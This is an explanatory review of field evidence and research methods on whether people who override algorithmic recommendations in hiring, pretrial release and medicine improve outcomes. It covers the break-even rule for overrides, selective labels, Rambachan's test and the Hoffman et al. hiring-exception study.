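# Does human discretion over algorithmic recommendations improve outcomes? The field evidence

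## What an override is and when it can help

Many organisations use statistical models to help decide whether to hire an applicant, grant a loan, release a defendant before trial, call a patient back for another scan or reorder a product. Often the model only supplies a *recommendation*, which can be a score, a probability, a ranking or a proposed action, and a person decides. An *override* is a decision that departs from the recommendation. *Discretion* is the authority to override, whether or not the person uses it.

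A person can override a recommendation by modifying it as well as by rejecting it. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026), a blueprint for software that records how clinicians respond to recommendations, has them accept, modify or reject each one. A doctor who keeps the suggested drug but halves the dose has overridden the recommendation, and so has a doctor who prescribes something else. Overrides are harder to identify when the algorithm gives only a score. A judge who sees "risk: 6 out of 10" has nothing to override until someone decides whether a 6 means release or detention, so researchers have to set that rule before they can count overrides.

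### Three ways to decide

A person can decide alone, an algorithm can decide alone, or a person can see the algorithm's recommendation and override it. Asking whether discretion improves outcomes means comparing these arrangements. The *algorithm-only benchmark* is the result that would have followed if someone had carried out every recommendation. Where people have discretion, this benchmark is hypothetical and researchers must estimate it. They often have to do so with *selective labels*, which are outcomes that can be observed only for some cases because of the decision itself. For example, a bank never learns whether an applicant it turned away would have repaid.

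An algorithm can "help" people in two senses. *Augmentation* means that a person with an algorithm does better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that the two together do better than either one alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, describe an experiment in which the task changed but the interface, the pool of participants and the accuracy of the AI stayed the same. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. This was augmentation without synergy, because people did 14 points better with the AI but still 4 points worse than the AI alone. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%, so there was synergy as well. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people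 who are better than the algorithm at a task are also better at judging when to trust it.

Augmentation is a sensible measure where law or safety rules out full automation, but it is little help in judging overrides. A person who never overrides the algorithm gets exactly its results, so any difference between the person using the algorithm and the algorithm alone comes from overrides. A hospital's doctors can do better with an AI than they did without it, even if their overrides, taken together, do harm.

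For an override to help, the person usually needs *private information*, meaning facts relevant to the outcome that the algorithm does not have. Much of it is *soft information*, knowledge from conversation or observation that is hard to record as data, such as a loan officer's impression of how a shopkeeper talks about her debts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value $v$ of such knowledge, or of any other signal, as the largest cut in expected loss that someone could get by using it optimally. If the person's knowledge is $H$ and the algorithm's output is $A$, the algorithm can add at most $v(A,H) - v(H)$ to what the person could achieve alone. The person's actual gain is that amount minus a "behavioral penalty" for combining the two badly.

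Compared with an algorithm whose output is already put to its best use, a person can add at most $v(A,H) - v(A)$, the value of what the person knows beyond the algorithm. The person improves on the algorithm only if that value exceeds the penalty. A very knowledgeable person may therefore add nothing, because the algorithm already uses the same facts. Another person may know something new but lose more than it is worth when combining it with the algorithm's output.

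### The broken leg

The classic example of private information comes from the psychologist Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* compared experts' judgement with formulas built on the rates of past outcomes. As Recht (2025) retells it in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, an actuarial table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the movies on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will rightly lower the probability to near zero, because the table doesn't account for broken legs.

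Four decades later, Grove and Meehl (1996) argued in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that such facts, though individually rare, may be so numerous that together they cover a sizable group of people for whom the formula gives the wrong answer. This is about as good a case for discretion as there is, because nobody can write all the exceptions into the formula in advance, but a person on the spot can recognise one.

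Meehl argued against relying on clinicians to recognise exceptions because doing so is itself a kind of guess, and its accuracy can be measured by counting how often clinicians are right when they insist that a patient is different. If a clinician is right less often than the table, Meehl wrote, "we would be well advised to ignore him."

In an early study, from 1943, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades using aptitude scores, high school records, personality and interest inventories, an eight-page personal form and an interview. They roughly matched an equation that used only the aptitude score and high school record when predicting women's grades, and did worse than it for men. By 1996, Grove and Meehl had counted 136 comparisons of experts with formulas. The formula was clearly better in 64 (by a margin like 60% of predictions right against 50%), the two were about equal in another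 64, and the experts were clearly better in 8. In most of these studies, the experts had all the formula's data and more.

Grove and Meehl also explain why the broken leg is a misleading model for most exceptions. Anyone can see that a man is in a hip cast, and everyone knows that the cast will keep him from going out for the evening. But a parole board member who senses remorse in a prisoner is inferring both that the remorse is real and that remorseful prisoners are more likely to stay out of trouble.

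They draw a stronger conclusion from the box score. When expert and formula agree, both are right or both are wrong, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If experts were right in most of those cases, they would be more accurate than the formula overall. They are not, so according to this argument, the experts' broken-leg exceptions tend to be mistaken.

This argument skips a step, as Grove and Meehl more or less admit a page later. In many disagreements, the expert has no special fact and has just put the wrong weights on the facts the formula uses, or weighted them inconsistently from case to case. Many such errors could outweigh a few good exceptions, and then telling experts to stop making exceptions would make things worse. The comparisons also didn't require the expert to have seen the formula's answer, and an expert who hasn't seen it can't override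 it. Grove and Meehl advised experts to set a high threshold for going against the equation, but they knew of no study that had tested whether exceptions made that way help.

Recht gives a theoretical reason why formulas do so well in these contests. Suppose an expert and a formula use the same recorded data and are scored by their average success. Then the best possible prediction for everyone with identical data depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group. A statistical formula estimates such rates from past cases, so the expert can tie at best. But the argument holds only if both have the same data and the future resembles the past. Private information breaks the first condition. The second often fails as well, since populations change and, as Recht points out, medical risk scores can go unrevised for decades. When either condition fails, a person could do better than the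 formula, but isn't guaranteed to.

### The break-even rule

Meehl's scorekeeping reduces to a short formula. Take a decision with two options, where both kinds of error cost the same. The person overrides a share $r$ of all cases, and the algorithm was wrong in a share $q$ of those. With only two options, overriding a wrong recommendation gives a right decision and overriding a right one gives a wrong decision. The share of correct decisions therefore rises by $rq$ and falls by $r(1-q)$, and the net change in accuracy is

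$$rq - r(1-q) = r(2q-1).$$

Overrides help only if $q$ is above one half, meaning that the algorithm is more likely wrong than right in the cases the person overrides. It isn't enough for the algorithm to be less reliable than usual in those cases.

Overrides can correct some of an algorithm's errors and still lower overall accuracy. For example, if an algorithm is right in 850 of 1,000 cases, its accuracy is 85%. A person then overrides 200 of its recommendations, and the algorithm was wrong in 30% of those. The person corrects 60 errors but spoils 140 correct recommendations. This leaves 850 + 60 − 140 = 770 correct decisions, so accuracy falls to 77%.

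Yet this person is skilled at spotting the algorithm's errors. Someone who overrode 200 cases at random would find the algorithm wrong in only 15% of them, so they would correct 30 errors, spoil 170 correct recommendations, and end at 71% accuracy. The skilled person finds errors at twice that rate and catches 40% of all the algorithm's mistakes while overriding 20% of the cases. But the algorithm is still right in 70% of the cases this person overrides. The person may vividly remember the 60 corrections and not notice most of the 140 spoiled decisions.

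An equally skilled person can raise accuracy by overriding less often. If the person overrides only the 50 most glaring cases, and the algorithm was wrong in 30 of them, accuracy rises to 86%. The person catches half as many errors as before, but accuracy ends up higher, which is the reason for the advice to set a high threshold for overriding.

The rule also limits how often anyone can usefully override. An algorithm that is 85% accurate makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases. Someone who overrides more than 300 of those cases will lower accuracy even if they correct all 150 errors, because more than half of their overrides will replace correct recommendations. In general, the limit is twice the algorithm's error rate, so it falls as algorithms improve. For an algorithm that is 95% accurate, it is 10% of cases.

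With more than two options, it is even harder for an override to help, because a person can rightly reject a wrong recommendation and then choose another wrong option. When the recommendation is a quantity, such as a dose or a price, an override helps only if it moves the value closer to the best one.

### When one error costs more than the other

In practice the two errors seldom cost the same. Missing a cancer is usually worse than calling a healthy woman back for a second scan. Let a false alarm cost $F$ and a miss cost $M$. A person who turns the algorithm's "no" into a "yes" removes a miss whenever the algorithm was wrong and creates a false alarm whenever it was right. That pays if $qM$ is greater than $(1-q)F$, or in other words if

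$$q > \frac{F}{F+M}.$$

For turning a "yes" into a "no", the threshold is $M/(F+M)$.

If a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the thresholds are 20% for adding a "yes" and 80% for removing one. Suppose the 200 overrides in the earlier example, with $q$ at 30%, all turned "no" into "yes". The person prevented 60 misses, avoiding 240 units of harm, and caused 140 false alarms, adding 140 units, for a net gain of 100. If the overrides all turned "yes" into "no", the person prevented 60 false alarms but caused 140 misses, for a net loss of 500 units. Accuracy falls to 77% in both cases, so it doesn't show which overrides helped.

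If the algorithm's designers chose its cutoff to maximise overall accuracy, but a miss does four times as much harm as a false alarm, the cutoff is too high. Lowering it might achieve everything the overrides did, without private information or human review. A fair algorithm-only benchmark therefore uses a cutoff that reflects the harm each type of error does.

### How overrides go wrong

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li describe discretion as a trade-off in which the firm gets the use of its managers' private information but also takes on their biases and mistakes. Bias means consistently favouring or disfavouring some kinds of case for reasons unrelated to the outcome, as when an interviewer favours people from her own university. Noise is inconsistency, as when the same person would decide the same case differently on another day. Misweighted evidence means that the person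 has the right facts but gives some of them too much or too little weight. Incentives can also conflict, since managers may have preferences that do not align well with the firm's interests, according to NBER's *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*.

People can give an algorithm's recommendation more or less weight than its accuracy warrants. Giving it too much weight is called *automation bias* and leads to too few overrides, as when a person follows the recommendation despite knowing an important fact that the algorithm didn't consider. Giving it too little weight is called *automation neglect* and leads to too many overrides.

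A subtler mistake is to count the same evidence twice. A doctor reads a worrying test result, then sees an AI recommendation that points the same way, and takes it as independent confirmation when the AI based it largely on the same test. In the model of Amin and colleagues, this can leave a person with a weak AI worse off than with no AI, if the person and the AI share enough of their evidence. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and also treated them as independent of their own information.

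Some overrides look like failures only because the outcome measure leaves out a goal the decision-maker is pursuing, known as an *omitted payoff*. Recht notes that doctors and judges often consider benefits that a statistical evaluation doesn't capture. For example, a judge might release a defendant against the recommendation because the defendant is the only person looking after two small children. If researchers count only missed court dates, the release will look like a mistake if the defendant misses his date and like luck if he doesn't. The judge's reason is an omitted payoff if the public would endorse it and a conflicting incentive if not, but researchers can't determine which from outcome data.

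## How researchers measure the effect of overrides

The break-even rule depends on $q$, the share of overridden recommendations that were wrong, which researchers can rarely work out from an organisation's records. They may be tempted instead to compare outcomes in cases where people overrode the algorithm with outcomes in cases where people accepted its recommendation.

Comparing overridden cases with cases where people followed the algorithm is misleading because people don't pick cases to override at random. A doctor may override mostly when a patient's condition is complicated, and complicated patients do worse whoever decides. A loan officer who approves some low-scoring applicants will probably see more defaults among them than among the high scorers, even if she picks the best of the low scorers. The right comparison is between the outcomes of the overridden cases and the outcomes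 the same cases would have had under the algorithm's recommendations.

### An invented example with 1,000 defendants

In an invented example, an algorithm recommends releasing 700 of 1,000 defendants before trial and detaining 300. The judge sees the recommendations and also releases 700 people, but not the same 700. For now, the only outcome that counts is whether a released defendant misses his court date.

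| Algorithm recommends | Judge decides | Defendants | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 600 | 60 |
| Detain | Release | 100 | 25 |
| Release | Detain | 100 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 200 | Unknown |

Among released defendants, 25% of the 100 whom the judge released against the recommendation missed court, compared with 10% of the others. A higher rate is expected in the first group because the algorithm had flagged those defendants as risky, so the gap alone doesn't show that the judge decided badly. The comparison also leaves out the judge's other 100 overrides, which have no outcomes because those defendants were detained.

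If the court had followed every recommendation, it would have released the 100 people whom the judge detained against the algorithm's advice. Let $x$ be the number of them who would have missed court. The judge's decisions led to 85 missed dates, and the algorithm's would have led to $60 + x$. Since $x$ could be anything from 0 to 100, the algorithm-only benchmark lies between 60 and 160. The overrides may have added 25 missed dates or prevented 75, and the records fit both equally well. (The 200 people whom both would detain make no difference.)

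The judge made 200 overrides. The algorithm was wrong about the 75 people it would have detained who came to court, and about $x$ of those it would have released, so

$$q = \frac{75 + x}{200},$$

which lies between 37.5% and 87.5%. The overrides break even at $x = 25$.

If an analyst assumes that the 100 detained people would have behaved like released defendants with similar records, $x$ is 10 and the overrides added 15 missed dates. But if the judge detained many of them because they had said in court that they were about to leave the state, $x$ might be 40, and the overrides would have prevented 15 missed dates. The analyst's assumption implies that the judge had no useful private information, which is what the study is supposed to test.

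Employers have the same selective labels problem, because they don't see how the people they didn't hire would have performed. *The Selective Labels Problem* points out that the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of the population.

### Narrowing the range

One response is to ask how strong the private information would have to be to change the conclusion. *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) does this for bail. It assumes that some unrecorded fact affects both the judge's decision and the defendant's behaviour, then tests how much this could change the estimates. In the invented example, the overrides look harmful unless the detained defendants were at least two and a half times as likely to miss court as released defendants with similar records. Readers can then judge whether a difference that large is plausible.

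Other judges' decisions can narrow the range further. Some courts assign defendants to judges almost at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar people. *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers* (Ludwig and Mullainathan, 2021) reports that in New York City, the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth did. Researchers can learn how some of the defendants whom strict judges detain would have behaved by looking at how the extra defendants whom lenient judges release behave.

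Suppose a lenient judge releases 95 of 100 defendants with clean records, and 10 of them miss court. If the judge had released the other five too, between 10 and 15 of the 100 would have missed court. A strict judge releases 60 of 100 similar defendants, and 3 miss court. Between 7 and 12 of the 40 she detained would therefore have missed court, or 17.5% to 30%. Without the lenient judge's data, the possible range would be 0% to 100%.

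Some uncertainty remains about defendants whom even the most lenient judges detain. *Man and machine* (2026) describes how researchers simulate several scenarios for these defendants, each with a different assumption about how strongly unrecorded information influenced the decision.

### Omitted payoffs

Omitted payoffs can distort the results even when no outcomes are missing. In the invented example with $x = 10$, the judge's overrides added 15 missed court dates. Suppose that 40 of the 100 people she released against the recommendation were caring for small children alone, compared with 5 of the 100 she detained against it. Her overrides then also kept 35 more of these carers at home. Whether that justified the extra missed dates is a question of values, but a count of missed dates leaves out the benefit.

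This problem is more serious for some decisions than for others. Ludwig and Mullainathan note that US judges are supposed to base pretrial release on a fairly narrow set of criteria, mainly the risk that the defendant will flee or endanger the public. Sentencing also involves culpability, remorse and society's sense of what an offender deserves, so a prediction of reoffending covers much less of what the judge has to weigh. This helps explain why so much research on judges and algorithms concerns bail.

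Researchers can partly deal with omitted payoffs by checking more outcomes. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) simulated an algorithm's release decisions and found that it could reduce every category of crime, including violent crime, while reducing racial disparities. That makes it harder to argue that the judges were trading one of these goals for another. But the check works only for goals with recorded outcomes, and court data may not include information about a defendant's children.

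Another mistake is to confuse the level of risk with the benefit of acting. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together?*, studied child protection workers who decided which families to investigate and saw a score for how likely a child was to enter foster care. The family at highest risk is not necessarily the one that an investigation would help most. A worker who overrides a high score for that reason, by choosing not to investigate, may well be making a good decision.

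The blog post *minimum criteria for studies evaluating human decision making* (2024) argues that any study implying that people decide badly must first make clear what the best decision would have been. That requires defining the unknown fact that matters, the information available about it, the possible actions and a rule for scoring those actions. Disagreement over the scoring rule underlies many disputes about overrides.

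### Rambachan's test for prediction mistakes

Private information and unrecorded goals can explain almost any decision. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2022) proves that essentially any pattern of release decisions is consistent with accurate prediction if every recorded characteristic may affect what a judge values, or if the missing outcomes may take any value. Showing that a judge predicts badly therefore requires assuming that at least one recorded characteristic doesn't affect what the judge values, and that the missing outcomes fall within some limits.

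The judge's preferences may depend on characteristics such as the defendant's race, but at least one other characteristic must matter only because it helps to predict the outcome. Past missed court dates are a natural candidate. The researcher also needs to limit the range of values the missing outcomes could take, and can do so by comparing the judge with other judges.

Now consider defendants who are alike in every characteristic that may affect the judge's preferences. A judge who predicts well releases those whose risk is below some line and detains those above it. Private information can move an individual across the line, but everyone she releases is still below it and everyone she detains is still above it. So no group of released defendants should miss court more often than any group of detained defendants would have. In symbols,

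$$\mu_1(x) \le \bar{\mu}_0(x') \quad \text{for every pair of groups } x \text{ and } x',$$

where $\mu_1(x)$ is the observed rate of missed court dates among released defendants in group $x$, and $\bar{\mu}_0(x')$ is the highest rate the data allow among detained defendants in group $x'$.

The strict judge in the earlier example detained 40 people with clean records, of whom at most 30% would have missed court. Suppose she also released some defendants with long histories of missing court, and 45% of them missed it again. She could have reduced missed court dates without jailing more people by detaining some of the second group and releasing the same number from the first. Neither private information nor any preference that the first assumption allows can explain why she detained the first group and released the second.

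Rambachan applies the test to New York City judges from 2008 to 2013 and estimates that at least 20% made systematic mistakes in predicting missed court dates. These judges treated predictably low-risk and predictably high-risk defendants too similarly. In his simulations, letting an algorithm decide only the cases of defendants with the highest and lowest predicted risk never made results worse and improved them by up to 20%, under pessimistic assumptions about the missing outcomes. Letting it decide all of these judges' cases could make results up to 25% worse, depending on how much weight jailing got relative to missed court dates.

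The 20% is a lower bound, since a judge can pass the test and still predict badly. A judge can also fail it without predicting badly, if she cares about something that the researcher assumed was useful only for prediction. Rambachan suggests repeating the test with different assumptions about preferences to see whether the result holds. The test also covers all of a judge's decisions, not just overrides. But unlike raw comparisons of judges with algorithms, it offers a principled way to separate mistakes from reasonable disagreement.

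### What each design identifies

The most direct way to measure the effect of discretion is to grant it at random. Researchers make the recommendation binding in some cases, let a person override it in others, and compare the results. The difference is the effect of allowing overrides, including any change in how carefully people work when they have the final say. Such trials are hard to run when the stakes are high. Grimon and Mills had to estimate an algorithm-only benchmark because making the algorithm's decisions binding was legally and practically infeasible.

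Randomising who sees the recommendation is usually easier. In a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a risk tool based on age and criminal history, in a random subset of bail hearings. The judge then chose between cash bail and release on a promise to return. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) used 1,891 cases from the trial to work out what researchers can learn from this design.

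Selective labels are a problem here too, because nobody knows how a defendant who got cash bail would have behaved without it. But randomisation makes the two groups alike, so each should contain the same share of people who would behave well without bail. Suppose that, per 1,000 cases, showing the recommendation raises the number of such people whom the judge releases without bail from 615 to 635. The judge must then be setting needless bail for 20 fewer people. If the number who are released without bail and misbehave rises from 85 to 90, the judge makes 15 fewer errors overall. The total number of needless bail decisions is still unknown, but the change in it is not. If a needless bail decision costs $c$ times as much as a bad release, the change in harm is

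$$\Delta(\text{released, misbehaved}) - c \, \Delta(\text{released, behaved}).$$

The method fails if defendants learn of the recommendation and change their behaviour, or if seeing recommendations in some cases changes how the judge decides other cases. It also treats bail as the right decision for anyone who would misbehave without it, even if they would also misbehave with it.

To measure the effect of allowing overrides, researchers have to compare people using the algorithm with the algorithm alone. Suppose people are right 70% of the time alone and 75% of the time with the algorithm, so showing them the recommendation raises accuracy by five percentage points. If the algorithm alone is right 72% of the time, overrides raise accuracy by three points, but if it is right 80% of the time, they lower it by five. Without an algorithm-only arm, a trial can show that people do better with the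 algorithm than without it (augmentation), but can't by itself show that the combination does better than either one alone (synergy).

In Dane County, the judge's decision differed from the recommendation in 30.1% of cases when the judge didn't see it and in 24.5% when the judge did. The trial directly measures the outcomes of decisions that changed because the judge saw the recommendation. But the value of discretion depends on the outcomes in the 24.5% of cases where the judge saw the recommendation and went against it.

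Researchers can sometimes learn more by calculating the range in which the algorithm-only result must lie, as in the example with 1,000 defendants. The uncertainty comes from people whom the algorithm would release without bail and the judge would not, so the range narrows as the two agree more. In Dane County, these people made up only 7.4% of the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation, few enough for Ben-Michael and colleagues to reach a conclusion from interim data. They found that following every recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge's own decisions when the outcome was missed court dates or new violent crime.

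When decision-makers receive similar cases almost at random, researchers can also compare their results without running a trial. If those who override more often get worse outcomes, that is evidence against their overrides, though they may differ in other ways too. A judge may also override simply because she wants to release more people than the algorithm's designers did. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) accounts for this by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate.

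Cut-off designs compare cases just above and just below the score at which the recommendation changes. If an algorithm recommends detention above 60 on a 100-point scale, defendants who score 60 and 61 are nearly alike but get opposite recommendations. A jump in detentions or missed court dates between them is evidence of the recommendation's effect. The estimate applies only near the cut-off, so it provides little evidence about overrides of very high or very low scores. Even at the cut-off, it measures the effect of the recommendation and not of the authority to override it.

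In a reader study, professionals assess past cases with and without the algorithm, and researchers score their answers against a reference standard set by experts. Because every case has a reference answer, researchers can also score the algorithm alone on the same cases and test for both augmentation and synergy. However, an answer counts as correct if it matches the experts' answer, even when the experts are wrong. Agarwal and colleagues, for example, used five radiologists as their experts. Medical records often can't replace the experts' judgment, because most chest conditions have no definitive test, and where one exists, whether a patient gets it depends partly on what the radiologist recommended. The professionals also know that their decisions won't affect a patient's care.

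Finally, researchers can simulate algorithm-only decisions using past cases. Ludwig and Mullainathan describe a way to do this that avoids most of the missing outcomes. Suppose lenient judges release 80 of every 100 defendants, of whom 12 miss court, while strict judges release 70, of whom 9 miss court. The researcher has the algorithm choose 10 more people to detain from the lenient judges' 80, all of whose outcomes are known. If 6 of those 10 missed court, the remaining 70 include only 6 who did, compared with 9 among the 70 released by the strict judges. This improvement can't be attributed entirely to the algorithm, because the lenient judges had already chosen 20 people to detain, perhaps using information the algorithm didn't have.

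In one of Kleinberg and colleagues' simulations, an algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. The judges in the comparison decided without the algorithm, so these figures are estimates of what automation might achieve, not of what overrides do. A simulation can measure overrides only if the people in the data saw the recommendations. Rambachan adds that pooling judges, as this simulation does, assumes they have the same preferences and the same kind of private information.

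| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly granting discretion | The effect of allowing overrides | Often unlawful or impractical when stakes are high |
| Randomly showing the recommendation | Augmentation, and sometimes limits on how the algorithm alone would compare | No algorithm-only arm |
| Comparing people who get similar cases | Differences in results between decision-makers, and limits on missing outcomes | People differ in more than their overrides |
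| Cut-off designs | The effect of a recommendation near the cut-off | Little information about other cases |
| Reader studies of past cases | Augmentation and synergy on the same cases | Experts' agreement stands in for the truth, and nothing is at stake |
| Simulated algorithm-only decisions | An estimate of the algorithm-only benchmark | Sensitive to missing outcomes and omitted payoffs |

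## Hiring managers who overrule job tests

Because of selective labels, an employer can't easily tell whether a manager who overrides a hiring test knows something the test missed or is making a mistake. Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same workplace, some of whom mostly followed the test's ratings while others often hired against them, to see whose hires stayed longer.

### The test and the jobs

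The data came from a company that sells a hiring test to employers. Fifteen of its clients used the test to fill one kind of low-skilled service job. The researchers couldn't name the job, but they compared it to data entry, call-centre work or grading standardised exams. Applicants spent 30 to 60 minutes answering online questions about their computer skills, personality, reasoning and likely behaviour in work situations. An algorithm built on earlier workers' answers and their later job performance then rated each applicant green (high potential), yellow (moderate) or red (low). About 48% were rated green, 32% yellow and 20% red.

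The managers were recruiters in human resources departments, who mostly didn't supervise the people they hired. They had résumés and interviews as well as the rating, so they may have had information that the rating didn't capture. Employers urged them to consider the rating but left them a lot of room to overrule it.

The main outcome was how long a worker stayed. Turnover was expensive in these jobs because new hires spent their first weeks in paid training and the median worker left after 99 days.

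Employers introduced the test at different times in different places, so Hoffman and colleagues could estimate its effect from about 266,000 hires at 127 locations. After accounting for location, month of hire, local unemployment and trends at each location, they found that testing lengthened tenure by 0.23 log points, or just over 25%. The gain was about 14% when they counted only jobs that had already ended. ERE's *Tests Are Better at Hiring Than You*, a trade article about an early draft, reported a gain of 15%.

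This is evidence of augmentation. It shows that the ratings contained useful information and that at least some managers used it, but not whether managers were right to overrule the ratings.

### The exception rate

Hoffman and colleagues call an override an "exception". A manager makes one by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a yellow or green one goes unhired. They count exceptions within a pool, meaning everyone whom one manager was considering for one location in one month. If $G$, $Y$ and $R$ are the numbers of green, yellow and red applicants, with $h$ for hired and $u$ for unhired, then

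$$\text{exception rate} = \frac{Y_h G_u + R_h (G_u + Y_u)}{\text{highest value the numerator could take}}.$$

The numerator is the number of pairs in which one applicant was hired and a better-rated one was not. The denominator is what that number would have been if the manager had hired reds first, then yellows, then greens. The ratio can therefore be compared across pools of different sizes and colour mixes.

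Suppose a manager has three jobs to fill from a pool of five greens, three yellows and two reds. The manager hires two greens and a yellow, leaving three greens unhired, which makes 1 × 3 = 3 exceptions. Hiring both reds and a yellow would produce the most exceptions possible. It would leave five greens and two yellows unhired, making 1 × 5 + 2 × (5 + 2) = 19 exceptions. The manager's exception rate is 3/19, or about 16%.

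| Hired | Exceptions | Exception rate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 green | 0 | 0% |
| 2 green, 1 yellow | 3 | 16% |
| 2 green, 1 red | 6 | 32% |
| 1 green, 1 yellow, 1 red | 10 | 53% |
| 1 yellow, 2 red | 19 | 100% |

The rate can't be used directly in the break-even rule, because it differs from the share of recommendations that the manager overrode. In the second row, for example, one hire in three went against the test, but the rate is 16%. In the real data, the average pool had a rate of 22%. Rates differed consistently between managers, with a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points.

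### Separating private information from bias

A high exception rate could mean that a manager is perceptive or that she is prejudiced. Hoffman and colleagues built a model to work out what would distinguish the two. In it, a manager's payoff from hiring a worker is

$$U = (1-k)\,a + k\,b,$$

where $a$ is the worker's value to the firm and $b$ is anything else that sways the manager. That could be a shared hobby, or a good impression from an interview that in fact predicts nothing. The weight $k$ runs from 0 to 1 and measures bias, a word that here covers honest mistakes as well as favouritism. The manager also gets a noisy private impression of $a$. The less noise it has, the better her private information.

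Managers make more exceptions when they have better information and when they are more biased. A well-informed manager will sometimes see that a particular yellow applicant is better than a particular green one, and a manager with a large $k$ will hire yellows because she likes them. More bias always makes hires worse, but better information improves them if the manager is unbiased.

Suppose that Ann overrules the test more often than Bob when choosing from similar applicants, and that her hires leave sooner. If Ann were unbiased, she would overrule it more often only because she knew more about the applicants than Bob did, and her hires would stay longer than his. They leave sooner, so Ann must be biased.

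This argument compares Ann with Bob, not either of them with the test. If workers picked at random from the greens would stay 110 days on average, while Ann's hires stay 115 and Bob's stay 125, an employer that took away both managers' discretion would end up with worse hires. That would be true even though Ann is biased and more exceptions go with shorter tenure. A negative link between exceptions and tenure shows that bias or error affects some decisions, but not that managers do worse than the algorithm alone, a benchmark the study doesn't estimate.

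The model also gives no way to distinguish between kinds of bias. A manager who gave the test too little weight (automation neglect) would make many exceptions and hire badly, and so would one who favoured her friends. Telling managers how their past hires turned out might correct the neglect but probably not the favouritism.

### Size of the link

Workers hired by managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation above average stayed about 6% less time. By one estimate, tenures would be about 15% longer at a firm staffed by managers at the 10th percentile of exception rates than at one staffed by managers at the 90th.

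Testing also raised tenure less where managers overruled the test more often. The gain was 0.23 log points at a location with an average exception rate. It was 0.14 log points smaller where the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, leaving an improvement of roughly 10%.

The 6% figure is not very precise, and with every control included it is only just statistically significant at the 5% level. It also depends somewhat on how one counts exceptions. One measure Hoffman and colleagues tried gives two points for each green hire and one for each yellow, and compares the total with the score expected from random hiring. On that measure, the link between managers' exceptions and tenure shrank to about 1.5% with full controls and was not significantly different from zero. Two other measures gave 6% to 7% with the same controls.

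### Were the applicants different?

Managers who made many exceptions may have had worse applicants to choose from, so Hoffman and colleagues compared managers at the same location and adjusted for the size of each pool, its mix of colours and the share of applicants hired. They also averaged each manager's exceptions over all their pools, an average of 18 per manager, so that one month of weak green applicants would have little effect.

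A harder problem is that the data record hires but not job offers. If every green applicant turns down an offer and the manager then hires a yellow applicant, the data show an exception that the manager didn't choose to make. This should happen less often in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, which account for 84% of hires, and the link held up in those pools. Still, a manager who is slow to make offers may lose green applicants to other employers and would then appear to be overruling the test.

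The most direct check on whether managers' exceptions reflect private information compares the applicants they chose first with those they passed over and hired in a later month. If they do, yellow applicants hired first should stay longer than the greens passed over for them. The greens instead stayed about 4% longer, though that difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence was clearer when managers had chosen red applicants first. Passed-over greens stayed roughly 14% longer than those reds, and passed-over yellows roughly 12% longer.

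This comparison is better than setting all yellow hires against all green hires. Among workers who had left, greens had stayed 122 days on average, yellows 110 and reds 92, but that gap doesn't prove that the overrides were bad, because a good exception only has to do better than the particular green applicant the manager turned down, who may have been well below the average green hire. However, the comparison includes only passed-over applicants whom managers eventually hired, and they may have been better than those who were never hired.

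### Did managers trade tenure for productivity?

A manager might knowingly hire someone who will leave the job sooner but work faster. To test this, Hoffman and colleagues examined output per hour, such as calls handled or exams graded, for about 62,000 workers at six of the firms. Managers with an exception rate one standard deviation higher hired people who completed 0.11 fewer tasks an hour, compared with an average of 8.4. The difference was not statistically significant, but the estimate was precise enough to rule out all but a tiny gain in speed.

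That makes a trade-off between tenure and speed unlikely, at least where the firms recorded output. The records cover only a quarter of hires, and workers had to last through training to appear in them. Managers may also have had other goals. Someone at the testing company told the researchers that recruiters always have targets for filling places, such as 20 new hires ready to start on 1 March. Hiring a yellow applicant who can start on Monday to meet such a target would bring an omitted payoff, something the employer asked for that neither tenure nor output per hour measures.

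### Which exceptions do harm?

An employer that wants to cap exceptions needs to know the effect of the ones managers would give up under the cap. Managers may make their best exceptions first, in which case the first few could help and the rest do harm. The 6% figure doesn't show whether this happens because it compares different managers, who may differ in skill as well as in how often they overrule the test. It also averages over everyone a manager hired, including greens.

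The check on passed-over applicants is more direct because it examines the exceptions themselves, but it also gives only an average. For applicants rated yellow, that average is near zero, which could easily result from a mix of good and bad decisions. The evidence against hiring reds over better-rated applicants is much stronger. Hoffman and colleagues also found that hired greens and yellows lasted about equally long whether their manager made many exceptions or few, but there was some sign that reds did worse under managers who made many.

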